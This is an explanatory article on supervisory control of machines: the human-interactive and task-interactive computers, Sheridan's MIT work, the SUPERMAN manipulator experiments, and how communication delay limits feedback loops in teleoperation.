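# Human-interactive and task-interactive computers: the nested control loops of supervisory control

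## Supervisory control and the loops it is made of

In supervisory control, a person gives a computer instructions from time to time and watches the results, while the computer controls a machine from moment to moment through its own sensors and motors. An airline pilot who enters a new altitude into the autopilot works this way, as does an operator in the control room of a chemical plant. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and his colleague William Ferrell proposed the name in 1967, while looking for a way to operate a mechanical arm on the moon from the earth. The form that later became standard has two kinds of computer. A human-interactive computer near the person interprets commands and summarises the state of the equipment. Below it, one or more task-interactive computers near the equipment carry out the commands.

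### The control loop

A car's cruise control is a small but complete control loop. The driver chooses a target speed, say 100 km/h, which is the set point. A sensor measures the car's speed. A controller, which in a modern car is a program, subtracts the measured speed from the set point to get the error, and uses the error to compute a command for the actuator, the part that acts physically on the machine. Here the actuator is a small motor that opens and closes the throttle. The new throttle position changes the speed, the sensor measures the change, and the cycle repeats. This return of the measurement to the controller is called feedback, and a loop that has it is a closed loop. In an open loop, the controller issues commands without measuring their effects.

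Suppose that each unit of throttle adds 1 km/h to the speed at which a car settles, so that 100 units give 100 km/h on a flat road, and that a hill takes away 20 km/h. An open-loop cruise control would hold the throttle at 100 units, and the car would climb at 80 km/h. A closed-loop control would add 4 units of throttle for every km/h of error, the amount by which the speed falls short of 100 km/h. If the error is e, the throttle is at 100 + 4e units and the car settles at 100 + 4e − 20 km/h. This speed must equal 100 − e, so 5e = 20, the error is 4 km/h, and the car climbs at 96 km/h. In general, a controller that adds K units per km/h of error reduces a disturbance of size d to an error of d/(1 + K). Real controllers usually add a term that keeps growing for as long as any error lasts, which removes the remaining 4 km/h.

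The controller in this example responds to the loss of speed and never measures the hill, so it would respond the same way to a headwind or a heavy trailer.

The driver closes another loop around the cruise control by watching the road and changing the set point every few minutes. The fast loop close to the task is called the inner loop, and the slower one that sets its target is the outer loop. A home thermostat works the same way, with temperature in place of speed. The chapter on supervisory control in the US National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) traces supervisory control in process plants back to adjustable controllers of this kind.

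### Manual, computer-mediated and supervisory control

The car example also shows how supervisory control differs from related kinds of control. In an old car without cruise control, the driver has direct manual control. The pedal pulls a cable that opens the throttle, and the driver reads the speedometer, judges the error in speed and adjusts the pedal. The loop stops working as soon as the driver stops attending to it.

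Many newer cars have no throttle cable. A sensor reads the position of the pedal and a computer turns that reading into a throttle opening, perhaps smoothing out jerky pedal movements. The driver now controls the car through a computer, but the computer has no target speed, so it works open loop with respect to speed and the driver still has to do all the correcting. Switching on cruise control creates a very modest form of supervisory control, in which the computer does the correcting while the driver chooses the set point and has to notice when 100 km/h is no longer a sensible speed.

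Real systems mix these arrangements. The Apollo astronauts, many of them test pilots highly skilled at continuous manual control, had to learn to run their spacecraft from a keyboard, using "verbs" for operations and "nouns" for the data to operate on. They still turned the vehicle and landed it by hand. But according to the National Research Council, the public seldom appreciated that electronics stabilised these manual loops and that automatic functions ran alongside them.

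In 1978 Sheridan's laboratory at MIT defined supervisory control as a hierarchy. At the bottom is a device with sensors, actuators and a computer that can make decisions and control itself for short periods under restricted conditions. Above it, a person monitors the device from a distance and intermittently operates it directly or reprograms it. A car's cruise control fits the limits on time and conditions, since it can hold a speed on its own only until road conditions require a change, but its driver is not at a distance. The laboratory probably included distance because it was working on undersea vehicles at the time. Sheridan dropped this condition in a later survey of the field, *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, where he wrote that the subordinate machine need not be remote.

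### The strict and the broad definition

*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a 1983 workshop of nine specialists, gives two definitions of supervisory control. In the strict sense, one or more people set the initial conditions for a computer, adjust it intermittently and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes a control loop through external sensors, actuators and the task environment. In the broad sense, the computer only has to make a complex transformation, such as condensing raw data into an integrated display or expanding a person's command into detailed control actions, even if it gets no immediate feedback on those actions.

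The two differ in whether the loop runs out through the world and back without passing through the person. If it does, the computer can act on new information with only a blanket authorisation from the supervisor. Otherwise, the computer may calculate a great deal, but it carries out its detailed actions open loop, and any correction has to wait for the person.

A routine for a mechanical arm can use feedback from the task in one part and not in another. In *Superman*, a 1979 MIT report, Brooks and Sheridan described a system that let an operator teach an arm a routine and then start it with one button. One routine took a nut off a bolt and put it in a box. The arm gripped the nut, turned its hand 180 degrees and pulled. If the force on the hand rose above a threshold, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go, returned to its starting position and turned again. If the force stayed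 low, the nut was free. This part of the routine closes a loop through the task, because a measurement of the nut determines the next action. For the other part, the operator had recorded a position above the box, and the arm moved there and opened its jaws. The arm's motors still corrected their own positions, but no sensor detected the box, so if someone had moved it, the arm would have dropped the nut on the floor and finished the routine as usual.

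An operator who presses the button sees much the same thing in both halves. Sheridan and Hennessy note that in supervisory control generally, the supervisor always sees and acts through the computer, and so may not know whether the computer's fine behaviour is open loop or closed loop. The difference shows only when something is not where the programmer assumed it would be.

Neither definition has a precise boundary. The workshop report counts a lift attendant who presses the "door open" button for an approaching passenger, overriding the automatic closing of the door, even though the "computer" is only a few electrical relays. The broad definition also covers almost any software that processes data for somebody running a process. Sheridan's (1984) *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* is stricter. It excludes the advisory programs of the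 day for medical diagnosis and geological prospecting, and its glossary describes a person who specifies subgoals to a computer, which then works automatically to achieve them. The strict sense is more useful for engineers, because questions about how fast a loop must run, or which faults its corrections might hide, arise only where a computer closes a loop.

Control theorists also have a "supervisory control theory" of discrete-event systems, which is a different subject. In that theory, a formally derived supervisor blocks certain events so that a system never runs through a forbidden sequence.

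### A supervisor and a staff

The word "supervisory" comes from an analogy with offices and workshops. A supervisor gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions. The staff also gather detailed information about the results and summarize it for the supervisor. Sheridan and Hennessy say that automated subsystems allow the same kind of exchange between a person and a physical process, and that how closely a supervisor must be involved depends on how intelligent the staff are. They list five things the human supervisor does: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning from experience. Brooks and Sheridan add that a supervisor has to trust subordinates to do as directed.

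The analogy also gives a reason for keeping a human supervisor. Brooks and Sheridan quote Sheridan's remark that engineers automate what they understand and can predict, and hope the human supervisor will take care of the rest. The remark explains why designers leave certain tasks to people, but it is not evidence that people do those tasks well.

In nearly every system in this field, broad instructions go down and condensed reports come up, as they do between a supervisor and human staff. The comparison is less accurate for the subordinate itself. A human assistant can question a foolish order and will normally look for a missing box. The relays behind a lift door do neither, yet in 1984 they counted as a subordinate. How much a given computer resembles a staff member depends on what its designers built into it, so it has to be judged case by case.

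Brooks and Sheridan also tested whether delegation is worthwhile. Their experiments used six tasks: fetching a tool, returning it, removing a nut, taking a sample, operating a valve and digging. They deliberately chose conditions that favoured manual control, with good visibility and no signal delay. Even so, they concluded that supervisory control could improve on every form of manual control except one, in which the operator moves a replica of the arm by hand and feels the forces on the real arm. Supervision therefore had some value in the laboratory even without a slow connection to work around, though a person with a good enough sense of touch at a distance may not need it.

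### Where the two names come from

The idea of supervisory control arose from the problem of communication delay. Sheridan recalls that laboratory experiments had shown by 1965 how hard it is to control a distant arm or vehicle through a time delay, and that the lunar lander Surveyor then demonstrated the problem on a real mission. A radio signal takes about three seconds to travel to the moon and back. "Supervisory control of remote manipulation" (1967) proposed putting a computer on the moon that could receive the command for a whole segment of a movement and complete it with local sensors. In the National Research Council's account, the scheme needed only that one computer.

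Other work at MIT also sought to replace continuous human control with occasional instruction. In the master's thesis *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, McCandlish noted that this would require some low-level intelligence in the machine. Sheridan and Ferrell (1969) presented *Human Control of Remote Computer-Manipulators*, whose title treats the computer and the arm as a single device, at an artificial intelligence conference.

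The abstract of Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) does not use the terms "human-interactive" and "task-interactive". It refers to "human supervisory control of semiautonomous systems" and to the relative roles of human and computer. Readers might credit the terms to this report because it is the usual reference for the field and the source of a well-known ten-level scale of automation.

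A year later, the two computers were present under other names. In the 1979 report, Brooks and Sheridan send the operator's signals through a "local" computer to a "remote" one. The local computer usually sends a coded, information-dense instruction, which the remote computer has to interpret before acting on it. If the terms "human-interactive" and "task-interactive" had been in use in the laboratory in 1978, they would probably appear in this report.

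The new names were in print by January 1983, in the supervisory control chapter that Sheridan and three co-authors wrote for a National Research Council survey. The chapter's text still uses "high-level" and "low-level" computers, but its diagrams are labelled "human interactive subsystem" (HIS) and "task interactive subsystem" (TIS). The names may be a year older, since the chapter cites a 1982 report by Sheridan for the hierarchy. The earlier terms "local" and "remote" suit a submarine and its mother ship but make little sense in a cockpit, where both computers may be a few metres from the pilot. The new names avoid this problem because they refer to what each computer deals with.

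In March 1984 Sheridan built up the arrangement in a series of diagrams. He started with a person and a process, put one computer between them, and then divided that computer into an upper, "human-interactive" part and one or many lower, "task-interactive" parts, typically with a gap in communication between the levels. In his glossary, the human-interactive computer is only the machine, whereas the human-interactive *system* also includes the person, the displays and the hand controls. The task-interactive system includes the process itself with its sensors and actuators. Other texts of that year use the terms less carefully. Sheridan and Hennessy use HIS for the supervisor and computer together in one passage, and for the computer alone in one of their diagrams.

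More recent writers avoid the confusion by abbreviating the names of the computers themselves, as HIC and TIC. Inagaki (2018) does so, citing a 1992 work by Sheridan, in the Japanese introduction *監視制御とは* (roughly "What is supervisory control?"). In his account, the HIC interprets the person's instructions, passes them on and presents information in a form that people can readily understand. The TIC is close to the controlled object and runs the feedback control.

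## The two computers and what passes between them

Sheridan's 1984 diagrams begin with a system that has no computer. A person watches displays and moves controls, and a process responds. The person has objectives and a mental model of how the process behaves.

Sheridan places a computer between the person and the process, which creates two loops. In the outer loop, the person sends commands to the computer and reads its displays. In the inner loop, the computer sends signals to the actuators and reads the sensors.

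Sheridan divides the computer into two parts. The lower part, the task-interactive computer, runs the inner control loop. The upper part, the human-interactive computer, exchanges information with the person in a language that suits people. It helps the supervisor with all five duties, from planning to learning from experience, and with detecting when a lower computer has finished its task or failed. Sheridan compares the lower computers to robots that someone watches closely and reprograms often.

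### The gap between the computers

Sheridan draws a gap in space and time between the two levels. Distance is the obvious cause. Brooks and Sheridan give figures for an undersea vehicle that has no cable and communicates by sound. Sound travels through water at about 1,600 metres per second, so a signal from a vehicle 1,600 metres down takes about one second to reach the surface. They put the capacity of an acoustic channel at only 30,000 bits per second, against 300,000 for a coaxial cable and 3 million for an optical fibre. A video picture of 128 by 128 points would take about two seconds to send, so it would begin to arrive after one second and be complete after about three.

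Commands are much shorter than pictures. A choice among sixteen buttons takes four bits, which the same channel could transmit in about a tenth of a millisecond. Coded commands therefore almost remove the bandwidth problem on the way down, but they do not shorten the delay, so each command has to cover enough work to keep the vehicle occupied until the next one arrives.

The gap can exist even when the computers are close together and the connection is fast. If an upper computer spends two seconds on each of ten machines in turn, each machine waits 18 seconds between contacts. Sheridan counts this sharing, which engineers call multiplexing, as a cause of the gap, along with the limits of telecommunications.

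### Coordinating and advising

Sheridan's next diagram divides the upper computer into two parts. One takes the person's commands and coordinates the lower computers. The other is a decision aid, which answers questions and gives advice. In 1984 such aids were usually expert systems, programs that apply stored rules from specialists. Engineers had first built them for work without severe time pressure, such as medical diagnosis, and were planning versions for nuclear power plants and for blowouts at gas wells.

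Sheridan compares the coordinating part to the command staff of an organisation and the advising part to its research staff. A wrong command from the coordinating part can move the machine, whereas wrong advice has no effect until the person acts on it. Sheridan adds that the two parts are rarely fully separate, because both depend on the same measurements and something has to divide time and resources between them. The adviser can also be a second person. If that person may give commands too, the diagram becomes much more complicated, since two people and two kinds of computer influence the same process.

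The table sets out what each part handles.

| Part | Receives | Stores | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-interactive computer: coordinating part | Commands from the person; reports from the lower computers | Routines and a model of the process | Subgoals to the lower computers; summaries to the person |
| Human-interactive computer: advising part | Questions from the person; some of the commands and measurements | A model of the process, often as rules | Answers and advice to the person |
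| Task-interactive computer | Subgoals from the coordinating part; readings from its sensors | Current set points and often a model of the process as equations | Signals to the actuators; reports to the upper computer |

### The models they store

Sheridan defines an internal model as a representation of assertions about the world, held in a computer or, hypothetically, in a person's head. It may be a picture, a table, a set of if-then rules or a set of equations. The lower computer's model is often a Kalman filter, a program that combines a prediction from the equations of motion with noisy measurements to estimate quantities that no sensor measures directly. Simple loops don't need an internal model; the cruise control in the earlier example has a rule for responding to error but no description of the car.

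Sheridan also proposes a measure of how much knowledge a model contains. Suppose a box could stand on any of sixteen squares. With no information, every square is equally likely, and the uncertainty is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A model that places the box on one square with certainty removes all the uncertainty, so it contains 4 bits of knowledge. If a model gives one square a probability of 1/2 and two others 1/4 each, 1.5 bits of uncertainty remain, so the model contains 2.5 bits.

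The measure depends only on how specific a model is, so a model can score 4 bits and still be wrong. Sheridan therefore adds calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match the truth. One of his formulas sums q log(q/p) over the squares, where p is the model's probability for a square and q is the true one. A model that gives the box's actual square a probability of 1/2 has an error of 1 bit. If it gives that square a probability of zero, the error is infinite. Bayesian updating on later evidence cannot correct this, because it multiplies each probability by a factor, and zero times anything is zero.

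The box in the nut routine from the previous section is an example of this. The routine stores a single position for the box and does not account for the possibility that the box is elsewhere.

### SUPERMAN: the machine and its commands

The nut routine ran on SUPERMAN, a system for "supervisory manipulation" that Brooks built for his master's thesis under Sheridan at MIT. It used a master-slave manipulator from Argonne National Laboratory with two almost identical six-joint arms. The operator moves the master arm by hand, and the slave arm copies the movement in the work area.

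One minicomputer with 64 kilobytes of memory did the work of both the upper and the lower computer. It read the operator's buttons, stored the commands and drew the screen, and also calculated the arm's movements and estimated the forces on the hand. There was therefore no gap between the two sets of functions, although an experimenter could add an artificial delay of up to six seconds.

The innermost loops ran outside the minicomputer. Each joint had an analogue circuit that compared the joint's position with a set point from the computer and drove the motor in proportion to the difference. Brooks deliberately left out the term that keeps growing for as long as an error lasts. As a result, a joint that was held back settled short of its set point by an amount that reflected the torque on it, just as the 4 km/h error in the cruise control example reflected the steepness of the hill. The program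 could therefore estimate the force on the hand from the joint errors, without a force sensor. The estimate was approximate because the arm's weight and friction also produce errors, and Brooks and Sheridan recommend a sensor at the wrist for future systems.

To move the arm between two recorded positions, the program changed each joint's set point along a smooth curve instead of sending the final value at once. If a joint starts at angle q₀ and must reach q₁ after a time T, its set point at time t is q₀ + (q₁ − q₀)(3s² − 2s³), where s = t/T. This is the cubic curve that begins and ends at rest. The program worked out how long each joint would need and gave all six the time of the slowest, so that they arrived together.

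Brooks and Sheridan distinguish two kinds of command. A symbolic command has meaning only through a code, as when the operator presses a button labelled GRASP. An analogic command resembles the intended result, as when the operator moves the master arm to the place where the slave should go, or turns a knob further for more force. In the nut program below, six of the fourteen lines combine the two kinds, and the other eight are purely symbolic.

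### The nut program, line by line

The operator taught the routine by working through it once with the arm and entering each line at the right moment, so the operator was in charge of every line during teaching. The table shows what the operator entered and what controlled the arm when the routine ran later. "Local loops" are the circuits at the joints and the jaws. DPATH, short for "discrete path", records the arm's current position as a place to stop. The forces and distances are in the system's own units.

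| Line | What the operator enters | What happens when the routine runs | In charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. RELATIVE | Button | The computer recalculates all positions from where the hand is now | Program |
| 2. LABEL 1 | Buttons | Nothing moves; the line marks the start of the cycle | Program |
| 3. DPATH | Moves the hand onto the nut, then presses the button | The hand goes to the nut | Local loops, on set points from the program |
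| 4. GRASP 200 | Button, then force on the knob | The jaws close on the nut | Local loops |
| 5. DPATH | Turns the hand 180 degrees, then presses the button | The hand turns the nut | Local loops |
| 6. INCREMENT Y 300 | Buttons, then distance on the knob | The hand pulls away from the bolt | Local loops |
| 7. IF FORCE Y > 100 | Buttons, then force on the knob | The program runs line 8 if the force is above 100 and otherwise skips to line 9 | Program |
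| 8. GO TO 2 | Buttons | The nut is still on, so the program jumps to line 10 | Program, unless the person chooses another label |
| 9. GO TO 3 | Buttons | The nut is free, so the program jumps to line 14 | Program, unless the person chooses another label |
| 10. LABEL 2 | Buttons | Nothing moves; the line marks a place | Program |
| 11. INCREMENT Y 300, reversed | Buttons, then distance on the knob | The hand moves back to where it was before the pull | Local loops |
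| 12. OPEN | Button | The jaws let go | Local loops |
| 13. GO TO 1 | Buttons | The cycle starts again at line 2 | Program, unless the person chooses another label |
| 14. LABEL 3 | Buttons | The routine ends, and the arm returns to where it started | Program, then the person |

The operator has limited influence during a run. At any GO TO line, they can press a numbered button to send the program to a different label. They can also stop the routine or take control by pulling on the master arm, whose position by then usually differs from the slave's.

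Line 1 allows one recording to serve for nuts in different places. Suppose a hand uses a 20 cm wrench to turn a nut a quarter turn anticlockwise. If the hand starts to the left of the nut, it ends below it, and if it starts above the nut, it ends to the left. In both cases, measured from its starting point and facing the nut, the hand moves 20 cm forward and 20 cm to the right.

Let the matrix P₀ describe the hand's position and orientation at the start of the lesson, and let Pₖ describe the same at step k. The computer stores P₀⁻¹Pₖ, which is the hand's position and orientation at step k relative to its starting ones. If the hand later starts from Q₀, the target for step k is Q₀P₀⁻¹Pₖ. The computer then has to find joint angles that put the hand there. If any target is beyond the arm's reach, the computer cancels the routine before the arm moves and displays a message on the operator's screen.

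This geometry is the main model in SUPERMAN. It describes the arm thoroughly but includes almost nothing about the nut. The test in line 7 checks whether the nut resists the pull, but a hand that missed the nut or lost its grip would also meet no resistance, and the program would jump to line 14 as though the nut were free. The cycle also has no counter, so if the nut kept turning without coming off, the arm would keep working until the operator intervened.

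Brooks's routine for screwing on a bolt distinguishes more outcomes. It turns the bolt once and checks the torque, since high torque this early means the bolt has gone in crooked. It then pulls on the bolt. If there is little resistance, the thread has not caught. Otherwise, the arm keeps turning until the torque reaches a chosen level. The routine reports the outcome to the operator.

Once the routine worked, the operator could join it to the one that puts the nut in the box and save both under a single button. From then on, the operator could remove a nut with one analogic command (placing the hand on the nut) and one symbolic command (pressing the button). A screen listed the program, and a pointer moved down the lines as they ran.

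SUPERMAN was almost entirely a coordinating computer. Brooks and Sheridan call its language explicit, because the operator has to spell out how to do a task. With an implicit language, the operator would name the result, such as a free nut, and leave the steps to the computer. They judged that the computer's long planning times could cancel the advantage of shorter instructions. The tool routines could update their own model to a modest extent, through a command called ADAPT. Each time the arm fetched a tool, ADAPT recorded where the arm had found the rack, and the next run went to that position.

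### Testing the arrangement

Brooks and Sheridan, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, compared these routines with four ways of controlling the same arm manually. With switches, the operator moves the arm's hand in one direction at a time at a set speed. With a joystick, the speed depends on how far the operator pushes the stick. In the other two modes, the operator moves the master arm and the slave copies its position. One of these, force-reflecting master-slave control, also makes the master push back on the operator's hand when the slave meets resistance.

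Seven people took part. Brooks, the baseline expert, had more than 200 hours of practice. Four others had about 20 hours of training on average, and two had only three hours. They watched the work on television monitors, with either one or two camera views. The sampling task was to sort thirteen blocks into two buckets by size, and the digging task was to scoop up plastic beads that stood in for marine soil. Only Brooks performed the valve and digging tasks, while three people attempted each of the other four.

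The full design needed 1,120 runs, and Brooks and Sheridan reduced it to 680 by leaving out runs whose times they could calculate. To do this they split the time for a supervised task into two parts:

total time = set-up time + execution time

Set-up is the time the person takes to move the manipulator's hand to the nut or valve and line it up in one of the manual modes. Execution is the time the computer takes to run the routine, which is the same whichever manual mode the person used. Suppose that set-up takes 10 seconds with the master arm and 40 seconds with switches, and that the routine takes 30 seconds. The supervised totals are then 40 and 70 seconds. The computer has removed the difference between the modes from execution but not from set-up.

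The supervised times for the nut and the valve come entirely from this formula. The subjects did these tasks manually, and Brooks and Sheridan added the measured set-up times to the computer's fixed execution time. The sum leaves out any hesitation when a person hands over to the computer, so it may make supervision look slightly faster than it is. The tool tasks showed the largest gains from supervision. They needed no set-up because the rack was fixed relative to the arm and the operator only had to press a button.

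Overall, force-reflecting control was the only manual mode that supervision did not beat. It was slightly faster than supervision but more prone to error. The detailed results in Brooks and Sheridan's thesis report are less uniform. In sorting and digging, the master arm was faster than supervision even without force feedback. With the valve and a single camera view, supervision was faster than all four manual modes. Supervision's advantage in errors over force-reflecting control was also small in some cases. For fetching a tool, the difference was probably too small to be statistically reliable, according to the report. Nobody ran significance tests on the times.

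Brooks and Sheridan saw no reason in principle why a computer should be slower than a person using a force-reflecting arm, since it could copy the person's best movements. In practice, the computer spent time transforming coordinates, calculating paths and checking sensors, and it moved in rigid stages, while the human operators blended their movements and adapted them as they went. This explanation fits sorting and digging well, because in both tasks the person had to choose a new starting point on every cycle and the computer took over only for a short, simple movement.

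Other observations favour supervision. The two people with little training gained more from it than the trained subjects did. Subjects complained of tiredness and boredom during the manual runs, so the experimenters gave them rests. They happened to run the supervised trials back to back, and heard no such complaints. The manual modes therefore had the benefit of rested operators, although nobody measured fatigue.

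Sheridan and Verplank had predicted that manual times would rise faster than supervised times as tasks became more complex, so that supervision would take less time beyond some level of complexity. Brooks and Sheridan could not confirm or reject this because they had no independent measure of complexity. When they inferred one from the manual times, the order of some tasks, including the nut and the valve, depended on the manual mode. They also suggested that doing several tasks in sequence would favor supervision, since only the first would need a set-up. This requires the computer to know where each later task is, as it does with the box.

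Supervision also made a new error possible. In the sorting task, the operator gripped a block and pressed one of two buttons to send it to the bucket for its size. With thirteen blocks to sort in quick succession, subjects sometimes pressed the wrong button, and the arm carried the block to the wrong bucket. SUPERMAN checked the order of keystrokes as an operator wrote a program and rejected sequences that made no sense, but it could not catch this error because either bucket was a valid destination and nothing in the system measured the block's size.

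## Why the fast loops are closed next to the task

In the SUPERMAN experiments, supervisory control outperformed most forms of manual control even without a communication delay. With a long delay, the operator has much less choice between the two, because a control loop that waits for its own measurements has to correct slowly.

### How delay limits a loop

Suppose an operator on Earth slides a robot's hand along a rail on the moon by commanding its speed. The hand's position is the running total, or integral, of its speed, so engineers call this an integrating process. The operator commands a speed equal to K times the remaining distance. If K is 0.2 per second and the hand is 10 cm from its target, the command is 2 cm per second. The loop delay T is the time from a movement of the hand to the arrival of a command that takes that movement into account.

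For the first T seconds the operator still sees the hand at its starting point and keeps commanding the same speed, so the hand covers KT times the distance to the target. If KT is 0.5, the hand is halfway there before the operator's commands begin to respond to its movement. If KT is 2, it is already 10 cm past the target by then, and the next correction overshoots by more.

To find the exact limit, suppose the hand swings about the target in a sine wave of frequency ω, in radians per second (a full cycle is 2π radians). The controller multiplies the swing by K. The integration divides it by ω and delays it by a quarter of a cycle, a lag of π/2. *Time delays*, a set of MIT course notes (Frazzoli, 2010), shows that the delay leaves the size unchanged and adds a lag of ωT. For example, a wave that takes 10 seconds per cycle and arrives 2.5 seconds late lags by a quarter of a cycle.

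The correction has the same size as the original swing when K/ω = 1, so at the frequency ω = K. If the total lag at that frequency reaches half a cycle, or π, the correction pushes the hand away from the target instead of towards it, and the swing keeps itself going. The phase margin is the amount of lag still available before this happens:

phase margin = π − π/2 − KT = π/2 − KT

The loop is therefore stable only if KT is below π/2, about 1.57. Frank's *Control Theory Tutorial* (2018) simulates this process with K = 5. With a delay of 0.25 seconds, KT is 1.25 and the oscillations die away, but with a delay of 0.33 seconds, KT is 1.65 and they grow.

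Designers keep the gain well below the stability limit. A phase margin of 60 degrees, or π/3, requires KT = π/6, so K ≈ 0.52/T. Skogestad (2023) reaches nearly the same value by a different method in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, a review of control in process plants. His tightest recommended setting for this kind of process gives KT = 0.5, which would let the gain roughly triple before the loop became unstable.

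An integrating process is fairly easy to control, since the hand stays where it is if nobody commands it. Other processes run away by themselves, and these also set a minimum speed for the loop. Åström (2020), in *Feedback Fundamentals*, gives the example of balancing a stick upright. A short stick falls faster than a long one, so with a delay T the stick must be longer than about g(T/0.33)², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A person with a neural lag of 0.07 seconds needs a stick at least half a metre long or so, while a camera system with a delay of 0.02 seconds can balance one as short as about 4 cm. By the same formula, a person on the earth could balance a stick on the moon only if it were at least about 100 metres long.

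### A slipping object on the moon

For the round trip to the moon, T is about 2.6 seconds. A 60-degree margin then allows K ≈ 0.2 radians per second, so the loop needs about five seconds (1/K) to remove most of an error. If the hand drops a rock from one metre, the rock lands in 1.1 seconds under lunar gravity. The picture of the drop takes 1.3 seconds to reach the earth, so no operator there can catch the rock.

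With a delay of 10 milliseconds, the same formula allows K ≈ 52 radians per second, so 1/K is 19 milliseconds. Even on Earth, and with no friction from the fingers, an object falls only half a millimetre during the delay and about 4 millimetres in 29 milliseconds, the sum of the delay and 1/K. A loop this fast can therefore tighten the grip while the object is still between the fingers.

The delay on real connections to the moon may be longer than the travel time of light. *Fly Me to the Moon*, a NASA study of video calls between astronauts and their families, gives an expected one-way delay of 4 to 12 seconds.

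People can work through such delays, but they lose speed or accuracy. In *Quantifying Operational Constraints of Low-Latency Telerobotics for Planetary Surface Operations* (2017), operators took 150 per cent longer to explore a test site with a rover when the video delay was 2.6 seconds than when it was at most 0.4 seconds. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people driving a mobile robot became measurably slower and less accurate between 0.2 and 0.3 seconds of delay.

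An operator can avoid instability by moving a little, waiting for the result and moving again. Each correction then takes a full round trip, so ten corrections to a remote hand on the moon add 26 seconds. Sheridan wrote that continuous force feedback to the operator's hand does not work through a delay, in theory or in experiments, because the late push destabilises the movement. He suggested returning only unexpected or large forces, briefly, and reducing or cutting off the operator's own commands in the meantime. Results were less discouraging in *Human-Robot Interface for Teleoperated Robotized Planetary Sample Collection and Assembly* (2024), where operators with force feedback put a sample into a slot in 90 per cent of attempts without delay and 65 per cent with a round trip of two seconds, which the researchers considered unacceptable.

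Prediction can partly compensate for the delay. A computer on Earth can simulate the arm and draw its expected position over the delayed video, so that the operator sees the expected result of a command at once. The simulation can predict movements that the operator has commanded, but it cannot show a rock starting to slip until a measurement of the slip arrives.

### Reacting faster than a person

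Operators' reaction time also adds delay. Sheridan recalls that even without transmission delay, supervisory control had advantages in tasks where a distant operator reacted too slowly to avoid a collision or keep hold of an object.

The human hand also has a fast loop. The 2026 review *Neuro Inspired Robotics* reports that a person's grip force rises 74 milliseconds after a tiny slip, before any voluntary response. Anaesthetising the fingertips delays and weakens this reflex, so the signal comes mainly from the skin. The reflex is still slow for an object that is fully sliding. According to *Grip Stabilization through Independent Finger Tactile Feedback Control*, people take 60 to 80 milliseconds to begin a response and at least another 50 to 100 to build up substantial force. A freely falling object drops 6 cm in 110 milliseconds, the shortest total time.

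Machines can react faster when their signals take a shorter path. In *Near-sensor Computing for Rapid Visuotactile Perception*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pressed a pin into a soft pad with a camera behind it. A chip beside the camera reconstructed the shape of the dent and signaled a motor to pull back when the dent became too deep. The command came 10.2 milliseconds after contact on average, compared with 148.6 milliseconds in a system that sent its pictures to a desktop computer. The motor took about 20 milliseconds more in both systems.

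The extra time came from transferring and processing the pictures, and possibly also from the sensor, since the comparison system used a different commercial one. Distance contributed almost nothing, because the desktop computer was connected by a USB cable. The comparison system's timing was also irregular, with total delays between 108 and 260 milliseconds. A designer who wants a 60-degree margin at the longest delay has to set K at about 2 radians per second, although the average delay would allow 3.

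The table applies K = 0.52/T to these delays. The human and robot reflexes are single reactions, so their values show only how fast a continuous loop with the same delay could run.

| Loop | Delay T | K for a 60-degree margin | 1/K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover on the moon, longest delay tested by NASA's *Lunar Terrain Vehicle (LTV) Remote Teleoperation Studies Under Four Lunar Communication Latencies* | 8 s | 0.07 rad/s | 15 s |
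| Earth to moon and back at the speed of light | 2.6 s | 0.2 rad/s | 5 s |
| Touch sensor, desktop computer and motor (Zhu and colleagues) | 170 ms | 3 rad/s | 0.3 s |
| Human grip reflex (*Neuro Inspired Robotics*) | 74 ms | 7 rad/s | 0.14 s |
| Touch sensor, adjacent chip and motor (Zhu and colleagues) | 28 ms | 19 rad/s | 54 ms |
| Example of a fast local loop | 10 ms | 52 rad/s | 19 ms |

A fast grip loop also has to detect the slip. *SlipSense* (2026) tested a detector on objects that a machine pulled at fixed speeds. At 18 mm per second, the detector caught over 90 per cent of slips within 20.8 milliseconds. At 2 mm per second, the slowest detection took more than 0.4 seconds because the pressure pattern changed gradually. That is much slower than a 10-millisecond loop, but the object had moved less than 1 mm by then.

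Local control can save time on a whole task as well as on a reflex. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) had 16 people collect rocks with a simulated arm in virtual reality. Delay was not a factor in the comparison. In the supervisory mode, a person looked at a rock and pressed a button to confirm, and the arm picked it up by itself. This took an average of 18.43 seconds per rock, versus 47.65 with a joystick. Nearly three quarters of the saving came from the grasping stage.

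The joystick was better for precise placement, with smaller errors and more successes. The simulator also gave the arm the exact position of every rock, whereas a real arm would have to work this out from its cameras, so the saving on real equipment could be smaller.

### Cascade control

The operator's slow loop can direct a fast loop beside the machine through cascade control, in which the output of an outer controller becomes the set point of an inner one. For example, when an operator on the earth commands a mechanical hand on the moon to move at 2 cm per second, a local loop on the moon measures the hand's speed and adjusts the motor until the speed matches.

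Suppose a stiff cable drags on the hand and takes 1 cm per second off its speed. Without the inner loop, the hand stops where the operator's command just offsets the drag, which is when 0.2 × error = 1 cm per second, or 5 cm short. An inner loop with a gain of 9 reduces the loss of speed to 1/(1 + 9), or a tenth, by the same formula as for the car on the hill, so the hand stops only 0.5 cm short. The inner loop makes most of the correction before the position has changed enough for the operator to notice.

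Skogestad quotes a 1967 textbook by Shinskey for this advantage and several others, including that the inner loop compensates for equipment that responds unevenly. Opening a valve by the same amount may add much more flow in one part of its travel than in another. A flow controller keeps moving the valve until the measured flow is right, so the outer controller can treat the flow as something it sets directly.

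The inner loop corrects only what its own sensor measures. If the rail on the moon shifts sideways by 3 cm, the speed sensor does not detect it, and the operator has to find the error in the picture. A weakening motor does affect the speed, but the loop compensates for it as it does for the cable, and this can hide the fault from the operator.

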